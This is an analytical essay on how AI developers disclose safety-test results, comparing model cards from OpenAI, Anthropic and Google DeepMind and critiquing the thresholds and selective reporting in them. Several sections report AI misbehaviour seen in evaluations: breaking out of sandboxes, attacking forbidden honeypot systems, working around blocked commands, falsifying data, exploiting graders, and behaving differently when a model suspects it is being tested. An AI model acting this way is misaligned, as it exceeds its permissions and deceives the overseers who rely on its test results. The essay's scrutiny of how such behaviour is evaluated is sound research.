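| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Opus 4) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to pick | One correct answer | Every correct answer | One correct answer |
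| Human scores in the report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

Google published uncertainty but left out human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. These differences seem more likely to come from different teams' habits than from a considered policy on secrecy.

All the reports came out before STREAM, so the scores don't measure whether developers would follow the checklist once they knew about it. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. The results therefore probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed in spring 2025.

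The STREAM scores may also understate what these three companies disclosed. Anthropic's Opus 4 report described a controlled trial of how much AI helps people acquire and plan to use biological weapons, but STREAM doesn't cover such trials. The scores also don't cover reports on hacking or on models' own unsafe behaviour.

### A broader survey of companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes many more companies, but covers testing in less depth. The researchers scored 13 developers out of 100, using 100 indicators, each covering a particular disclosure. They invited companies to submit their own transparency reports. For six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI, they collected public information, with AI agents helping to search and people reviewing what the agents found. They also discussed the scores with companies, which could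 clarify their practices or disclose more.

The scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM, with an average of about 41. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more, even though it hadn't submitted a report.

These totals are a poor guide to what developers disclose about safety testing, because only 14 of the 100 indicators deal with the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Others cover topics such as water use, data workers' pay and the largest enterprise customers, so a company could describe its dangerous-capability tests in full and still score poorly.

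Wan and colleagues found that companies run and publish a wide range of evaluations, but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Their standard for reproducibility is demanding, since it requires code and prompts. They also found that only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test questions appear in a model's training data. Overlap could be a serious problem in a dangerous-capability test because it can make a model look more capable than it would be in an unfamiliar situation. The STREAM checklist has no separate criterion for overlap, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning it.

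The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a decline in transparency, but the 2025 edition added many new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, which makes the 2024 and 2025 averages harder to compare. Stronger evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025.

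### Who did the testing?

A report can describe a test's questions and scores in detail without disclosing who ran the test or what access they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined how reports cover these details. Its second version covers 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025, though the number differs between versions. Developers wrote 13 of the 20, and outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes) wrote the other seven.

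Staufer and colleagues scored each report on nine aspects, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. As with STREAM, they judged only the reporting, so a report could get full marks for review if the developer stated that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why.

| Aspect | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the test covered | 1.25 |
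| How testers ran it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for choices | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of testers | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports disclosed anything about the testers' resources, such as their level of access to the model, computing budget or time. Only three disclosed anything about how the testers were chosen, who paid them or what conflicts of interest they had. Even in those three, the details tended to be about the people who supplied a human baseline rather than the testing team.

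Outside testers reported their methods only slightly better than developers did. Their seven reports average just under 1.0 across the nine aspects, compared with 0.8 for the developers' 13. All seven scored zero on disclosing how the testers were selected and paid. This matters because independence is the main reason to value an outside test, and readers can't judge it without knowing who chose the testers and on what terms.

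The amount of detail also varied within companies. Across four Google DeepMind documents, average scores ranged from 0.56 for the model card for Gemma 2, a family of open models, to 1.44 for a long technical paper on Gemini 1.5. Some of this variation reflects the type of document, since a card is meant to be short. But someone who read only the Gemma card would have had a poor idea of what Google was willing to disclose.

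None of the 20 reports said when its results would go out of date, for example after a certain amount of further training. This is a practical problem because models change quickly. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

### Longer reports in 2026

The reports have grown since those surveys. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. The collection came to about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

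Campsie and colleagues asked whether the most useful facts about a model would fit in a trading-card-sized summary. They found it difficult to compare models even using developers' long documents. Some documents consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others devote much more space to safety tests or deployment decisions. The number of numerical tests each developer reports ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different subsets of tasks, levels of reasoning effort or harnesses.

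Free Systems' own trading cards have the same problem. The online set has since grown to 28 cards, and the one for GPT-6 Astra lists its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9. The caption explains what the benchmark measures but omits that the model got this score with OpenAI's memory features. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7%.

Longer reports still have advantages, such as room for unfavourable results and for explanations of how a test went wrong. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi described OpenAI's card for that model as "stingy" beside the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Any substantial report is also an improvement for companies that used to publish almost nothing. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI provided extensive documentation for the first time with Grok 4.6, in August 2026. But a developer can add tens of thousands of words without giving the few details needed to compare its results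 with someone else's.

### What Anthropic's recent reports add

The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes several details of the kind STREAM asks for. It says that Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and that the influence-campaign test used a version with reduced safety training. It describes a small drop in election-integrity results as within the margin of error. It also reports unfavorable results, including that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in the agent tests and did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance.

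Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic sells the same underlying model with stricter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.2. The table below gives the author's own reading of three tests of the model, two of ability and one of unsafe behaviour. It draws on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and on the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Unlike Reed and colleagues' results, these are not STREAM scores.

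| Test | Size | Result for Mythos 5.2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology exercise | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days | 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 |
| Finding known software flaws | 1,829 published vulnerabilities | 89.6% found | 81.3% for Opus 5.5, safeguards disabled |
| Weakened sandbox | More than 1,800 scenarios | Used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% | 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 39% for Mythos 5 |

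The three outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design, all of which tested the underlying model before release. To judge how much weight to give their work, readers would need details that Staufer and colleagues found missing from earlier reports, such as how much time and access the testers had.

In the biology exercise, teams worked on a scientific problem with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare earths. Anthropic reported the number of participants, the graders' estimates, the results for an earlier model, and the model's weaknesses, which included overestimating how novel its ideas were. This account is much more detailed than a percentage score on a private 33-question test.

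Some of the evidence is still weaker than it looks. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants (81%) said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 93%, even if we treat members of the same team as independent. The participants were also guessing, because they hadn't tried the task without the model. A comparable group working without it would provide better evidence.

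Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant operational problems caused by particular products and tools, and not necessarily by the model itself. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but if the tools held the teams back, a better-equipped team might score higher with the same model. Without this disclosure, readers would probably have attributed the low scores entirely to the model.

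Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model remained below the company's second biological threshold, but complained that readers need to know "what kind of higher number" would have crossed it. If 15 working days isn't enough, readers might reasonably ask whether 30 or 60 would be. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the spring 2025 reports.

The software test includes 1,829 vulnerabilities, enough to rule out sampling error as the explanation for the 8.3-point improvement. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points if we treat the results as separate samples.

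Train-test overlap is a bigger concern. Every vulnerability in the test had already been published, and TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.2, and therefore for Mythos 5.2, so the model may have read descriptions of some of the flaws during training. A separate score for vulnerabilities published after June would show how much that helped. Anthropic also relayed an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. This claim avoids the overlap problem if the bugs were new, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many bugs there were and which other models the firm tried.

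For its sandbox test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so a well-behaved model should usually fail. The margin of error on 3.1% is about 0.8 points, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are indistinguishable, but the fall from 21% for Mythos 5.1 is far too big to be chance. However, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and said that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it was being tested.

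### One developer's figures over time

Long reports are more useful for following one developer than for comparing several. Anthropic reuses many of its tests, so readers can compare its scores from model to model, at least until the tests become saturated. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's chemical and biological risk decision for Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated test for the second biological threshold dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026. Anthropic releases models quickly, so that card was already two Claude generations old.

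A published number can also help outsiders challenge a conclusion. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development attributable to AI. Thezvi later objected to a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly refute Anthropic's conclusion. Still, readers can see roughly how close the company is to its own figure and what the disagreement is about, which they can't do for the biological threshold.

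Anthropic may be moving away from such clear lines. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the company's February 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable because no single test captures a danger as complicated as biological weapons. But an overall assessment gives the developer more freedom to interpret the evidence after seeing it, so it becomes more important to say beforehand which results would be concerning.

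### Do the reasons for omissions hold up?

Developers rarely explain each omission, so Reed and colleagues suggested possible reasons for the gaps they found. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed, who writes evaluation reports, said that reports leave out how evaluators were selected and trained partly because of time pressure and partly because authors believe the technical details are enough to show that the work is good.

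Developers can publish test questions with the hazardous parts redacted, as OpenAI did in 2024 with test material on biological threats. McCaslin and colleagues show how far such redaction can go, using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the target characteristic and nearly the whole answer, but a reader can still see that the test requires a detailed laboratory protocol. Because OpenAI has published redacted material before, the lack of any sample question in its o3 report is harder to defend.

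Publishing one example out of 33 or 1,829 would have little effect on later scores, even if it leaked into training data, and the developer could stop using that example. The risk of leaks is a strong objection to releasing a full test.

Secrecy about elicitation is easier to defend, although Staufer and colleagues found detailed descriptions of the harness in a few reports, including Google's paper on Gemma 2. Google had less to protect than developers of closed models, because anyone can download Gemma 2 and build a harness for it. For the details that developers withhold, Reed and colleagues recommend an attestation that the elicitation followed good practice.

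IBM scored 95 in the Transparency Index and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It sells mainly to businesses, which may want this information before they buy, and it doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model. Its score is therefore better evidence of what a company can disclose when customers ask for it than of what a frontier developer can safely reveal.

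Uncertainty about how to interpret results could reasonably explain why developers don't state the conditions that would overturn a conclusion. A developer that commits to a rigid rule might later discover that the test was flawed. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which the developer could revise. Developers have already done at least part of this work. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test in its Opus 4 report.

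None of these reasons explains the missing confidence intervals or human scores. Publishing either wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and for the Virology Capabilities Test, at least one of the three companies published confidence intervals and at least one published human scores. Time pressure is a better explanation but still a weak one, because a developer that uses a published benchmark can usually copy the number of questions and the experts' scores from the original paper.

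## Which results do developers put first, and which decide the risk verdict?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a launch post, a short safety overview and a long system card. It has since corrected the card and added appendices. Most people will see only the scores near the top of the launch post. OpenAI based its risk verdicts mostly on other evidence, some of which appears only in the card.

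### One release, three documents

In the launch post, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The post's first scores are 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, and 100% on ExploitBench.

The opening also includes one safety result. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July while working on difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would do something similar. The model gets an extremely hard or impossible exercise, and a second copy of the prize is in a nearby system that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden system 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI explains why it built this "honeypot" test, but not why it led with those three benchmarks. It presumably chose them because Astra scores at or near the maximum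 on all of them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has seven numbered points and almost no figures. It lists unwelcome findings prominently, with Astra's Critical cybersecurity rating first and its reduced monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does) fifth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has far more results, and some of them differ from those in the launch post.

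| Result | Launch post | System card | Later appendices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot, GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Attacked the honeypot, Astra | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29% | 5%, including 0.3% by exploiting a gap in the block | 7.3%, including 0.3% |
| Tried to get round a warning, Astra | not given | 19% | 17.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical advice), Astra | 63.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

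OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of several tests for the September appendix, which may explain why Sol's honeypot rate rose to 59.6%. The updates don't explain the earlier difference between 48.2% and 55.4%. Neither change affects the comparison with Astra much, since Astra's rate stays at zero. The health score changed because OpenAI had misconfigured the original test, so the launch post understated the model's performance.

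The launch post's omission of the warnings result is more awkward. The post includes only two of the three tests of whether a model obeys restrictions, and Astra scored zero on both. In the omitted test, when a barrier such as an access-denied error stopped the models, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. There is a case for leaving this out, because OpenAI describes the situations as mostly low-stakes, and a fall from 64% to 19% is an improvement it could have advertised. Still, someone who read only the post could easily conclude that Astra always respects restrictions. The card warns against drawing that conclusion from a zero, and the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in its own simulations.

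The card also gives details that qualify the 100% score on ExploitBench. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt took control of the program. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated, because Astra could have read about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

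OpenAI raises the same concern in the launch post, well below the headline. It also reports there that Astra scored 39.0% on 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. The September appendix gives 31.5% for the same test and doesn't explain the change. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 100%, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. But they are better evidence of what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't read about. The launch table gives Sol's score as 5.5%, which makes Astra's about seven times as high. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that figure.

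One of the few figures in the overview comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which Astra got "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The counts in the card are 34 and 73. That difference is too large to be chance if the flags are independent, but it is about 7 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks. OpenAI also discloses that Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags in the tasks where neither model did so. This check is useful, but it can exclude only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

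### Good reasons to change a test

Developers have to replace tests as models improve, and OpenAI gives a reason for many of the changes in the Astra card.

| Test | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench (hacking) | Retired | Models had saturated them |
| OPQA (AI research problems) | Dropped from the suite | Some problems had no solution under test conditions |
| Protein binding | Retired | The name of a variable revealed that only one answer was right |
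| DNA design | Retired | The grader was another model's predictions, not laboratory results |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding software flaws) | New grader | The public grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash |
| Honeypot | Added | The attack on Hugging Face |

These are good reasons. In the protein test, some interim versions of the model used the variable's name to determine how many right answers to look for, so a higher score might have had nothing to do with biology. OpenAI also reported the two retired biology tests one last time. Astra scored lower than Sol on both protein binding (0% vs. 7.6%) and DNA design (11.3% vs. 13.7%), so retiring the tests didn't hide an increase in dangerous ability.

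A developer can change its tests for good or bad reasons, and even an honest change can favour the new model. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each gives a harmful answer to a different, random 10% of prompts. If the developer builds a test from 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer.

Several of Astra's comparisons with earlier models use tests built around those models' weaknesses. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. On the most severe biology prompts, Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent ordinary use. It also took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes the 98.2% more credible as a measure of Astra, but the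 size of the gap between the two models is much less informative. OpenAI likewise built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Prompt injection is another example. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so attackers' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan's outside test estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, which fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. Both results support the safety overview's claim that Astra is "significantly more robust", but a developer choosing a headline metric would find the internal result far more attractive.

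### Three improvements out of ten

A developer can mislead readers without changing any tests, simply by choosing which results to put first. Suppose a new model is no safer than its predecessor, and the developer runs ten independent tests, each equally likely to rise or fall by chance. There are 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely patterns of rises and falls. One pattern has no rises, 10 have exactly one and 45 have exactly two, so 56 patterns have fewer than three. The chance that at least three tests rise is

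1 − 56/1,024 = 94.5%

The developer could therefore almost always find three improvements for its launch post, and every number in the post would be accurate. The chance of at least three improvements is 99.98% with 20 tests and 50% with five. Scores on real tests tend to rise and fall together because the tests measure related behaviour, and this lowers the chance. If all ten scores always moved in the same direction, at least three would rise only half the time.

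Luck of this kind is a poor explanation for Astra's results. OpenAI tested models on realistic office tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes, and counted seven types of bad outcome. Without the instructions that tell a model when to ask for approval, Astra did better than Sol on all seven. That would happen by chance once in 128 times if the types were independent, which they probably aren't, but some of the differences are also very large. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra. Selection is more likely to exaggerate a real improvement here than to produce a false one. The gap is much smaller with the approval instructions, which users get by default. The overall rate of bad outcomes is 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol with them, compared with 3.4% and 18.8% without them.

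To rule out selection, a developer would have to publish a complete list of its tests, fixed before it saw any results, and then report each result or explain why it is missing. OpenAI explains many individual changes but doesn't publish such a list. A developer could still respond to a new threat by adding a test to the list later and recording the date.

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. But a developer that already knows a model's habits could write a test it expects the model to pass. The best compromise is probably to write the test after training, register it before running it on the new model, and publish the results whatever they are.

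### Does the charge of favourable selection hold?

Some of the evidence from Astra's release supports the charge. The missing warnings result is one example. Another is OpenAI's claim in the launch post that Astra is the world's most intelligent model. Further down the same post, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Three Claude models scored higher, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Fable 5.1 also beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 65.0% to 57.2%.

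The same rows are also evidence against the charge, because OpenAI could have left them out. Its choice of figure for blocked commands didn't favor Astra either. Sol retried or worked around a block in 5% of runs, but the launch table seems to count only the 0.3% in which it exploited a gap in the blocking system. Starting from 5% would have made the improvement to zero look larger.

OpenAI also published outside findings that weaken its own case. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Apollo had only three days and, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of the samples.

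In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a better score for spoken evaluation awareness, meaning that the model said less often that it suspected a test. Anthropic also told readers that its other analysis undermined this result, a caveat it could have left out. A model that mentions suspicions less often may have fewer of them, or may just not mention them.

Developers can also remove results after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card that compared how often models reason about their graders, saying this was "to reduce confusion". It recorded the removal in a dated change log, which is good practice. However, readers now need an older copy of the card to judge whether the chart was confusing or unflattering.

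The criticism therefore applies to parts of the launch post, but much less to the card. This difference is unsurprising, since the launch post is advertising and OpenAI's critics will read the card.

### How OpenAI decides on High and Critical

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes two levels called High and Critical. In biology, the concern at the High level is help for novices. To decide whether a model has reached that level, OpenAI compares the model's results on four tests of laboratory knowledge with "indicative thresholds", which it takes from experts' scores.

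| Test | Threshold for High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds, but it exceeds one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. This scoring deliberately overstates the model's ability so that safety training can't hide dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has also switched the virology test to the harder format that SecureBio recommends.

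The thresholds are less exact than they look. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends heavily on how well two or three people did. The count of three out of four also doesn't trigger the verdict automatically. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says laboratory uplift studies could still change its conclusion.

OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may have saturated them. Astra would then be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other. Retiring a saturated test makes sense for comparing models, but in a risk assessment, a saturated test is often one that the model has passed, so removing it removes evidence of danger. If developers kept only the tests that models still fail, that evidence would appear to shrink as models became more capable. OpenAI can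 avoid this by continuing to count the old results, and it has kept the High rating.

OpenAI uses four tests of prediction in biology for the Critical level, at which a model could either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human help.

| Test | Threshold for Critical | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
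| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

Astra crosses none of the thresholds, even though OpenAI also tested a version trained to refuse less and, on the last three tests, used whichever result was closer to the threshold. The thresholds are largely expert judgement. For those three tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that the thresholds were difficult to set and that it expects to change them. It doesn't say how many tests a model would have to pass to count as Critical. Reed and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the spring 2025 reports.

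Two SecureBio findings that don't fit into the table suggest more progress than the viral-shell test, on which Astra and Sol are practically tied. A version of Astra with fewer refusals reproduced biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to design usable proteins within the task's limits.

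### The evidence behind the Critical rating

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reached its verdict without a numerical threshold. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. ExploitBench can't show whether a model meets either criterion, because it gives the model known flaws and a description of each.

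The more relevant evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise the model for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

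These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is. The launch post describes them in one sentence and omits the times, but it reports the 100% near the top.

The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have emphasised the lack of successful attacks, or argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. The rating placed real burdens on the company, including stricter controls on its own staff's use of the model, though security customers can also take it as a sign that Astra is exceptionally good at finding flaws.

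On AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI found that Astra didn't reach High. The main evidence it explains is a test in which models look for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. Astra found 32, or 78%, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so even a model whose true success rate was 90% could have scored 78%. In the September appendix, OpenAI describes the same result as below the Critical threshold instead of the High one. This is probably a mistake, but it could confuse readers about the verdict.

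In every category, people rather than scores determine the final verdict. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. On safeguards, they work from an internal report that the public card only summarizes.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers substantial help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of weapon. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. A trial comparing novices with and without the model would be the most direct evidence on CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on exercises with experts, such as the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, and on an overall judgement of the results.

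Developers can also change how they define a level. By the time of its card for Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026, Anthropic had reworded CB-2. The test had been whether a model could help attackers obtain and use such weapons. It became whether a model could "functionally substitute" for expertise that only a few leading specialists have. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description without meeting the new one. Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.8 fell short of CB-2 therefore doesn't settle whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

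Anthropic also decided that Opus 4.8 didn't need a new risk report, because it didn't advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two biological tests, one of which tested whether it could evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic gave these results little weight. That may be right, because a weaker model will beat a stronger one on a few tests by chance, but the decision depended on Anthropic's judgement about which tests mattered.

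For AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. If a company's research becomes 2.4 times as fast in a year when it also triples its computing budget, someone has to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. Measurements of individual tasks don't solve the problem, because a speed-up on one task can overstate the speed-up of the whole project. For example, if coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes coding four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.6.

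A measured acceleration well above 2x that lasted several months should change Anthropic's verdict. Near that threshold, as with METR's estimate of about 1.9x, the verdict depends on what counts as "sustained" and how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a more qualitative argument, that the model still fell short of very good human researchers.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first level of help with cyberattacks, but not the level itself. A test score can trigger closer examination, after which experts decide whether the model could cause the harm that the level describes. The advantage is that a high score has a consequence even when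 the experts aren't convinced. But Google has to judge how far below the level to set the alert, and if the gap is too small, the next model could pass both at once.

### Is "very low" risk justified for Claude Opus 4.8?

Thresholds are even harder to set for a model's own unsafe behaviour, because there is no expert score to compare it with. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The main objection to this verdict is that the tests may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are supposed to measure. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the tests can detect the behaviour and the model acts the same way outside them.

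Anthropic looked for bad intentions partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which may reveal only a fraction of the cases. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how it might satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of a sample. In about 0.5% of the sample, the model seemed to be adjusting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

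Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in the card that monitoring written reasoning alone may not be enough to detect awareness of graders. It adds that the 0.5% figure depends on how the tool is prompted and includes cases Anthropic considers harmless, and that the open speculation appeared early in training and isn't obvious in the final model. But training could have removed the speculation from the text without removing it from the model, which makes the last point less reassuring.

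Evaluation awareness raises a similar doubt. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with this awareness, cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception both increased moderately. Anthropic responds that the awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough, and that the model's outward behaviour elsewhere didn't become more misaligned. But if the model is more honest when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how honest it is in ordinary use.

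As a check, Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have had no meaning, and one of them reduced spoken awareness about as much as the real ones did. The changes in behaviour may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general. That would weaken the evidence that awareness matters, but it would also mean that Anthropic's tool can't reliably show how the model behaves without awareness.

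Another concern is that the grader may share the model's blind spots, because both come from the same family. Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor, summarised the training records, scored the model on following Anthropic's written principles and, in a version with fewer refusals, helped run the automated audit. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's biases could affect the scores, and it tested whether the grader was more generous when told that the work came from a Claude model. This is a sensible test for favouritism, but it can't detect shared mistakes. If both models wrongly treat an action as harmless, the grader will approve it whether or not it is told that a Claude model did the work.

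The two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, only partly make up for this, because they covered fewer scenarios and the Claude models still did most of the auditing. None of these objections is evidence that Opus 4.8 is dangerous, and readers know about most of the problems because Anthropic disclosed them. But the same disclosures make it hard to defend the "very low" risk verdict as a finding from the tests. It would be more accurate to say that Anthropic found little evidence of serious misalignment, using methods that could miss it.

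## What do laws and codes require developers to disclose?

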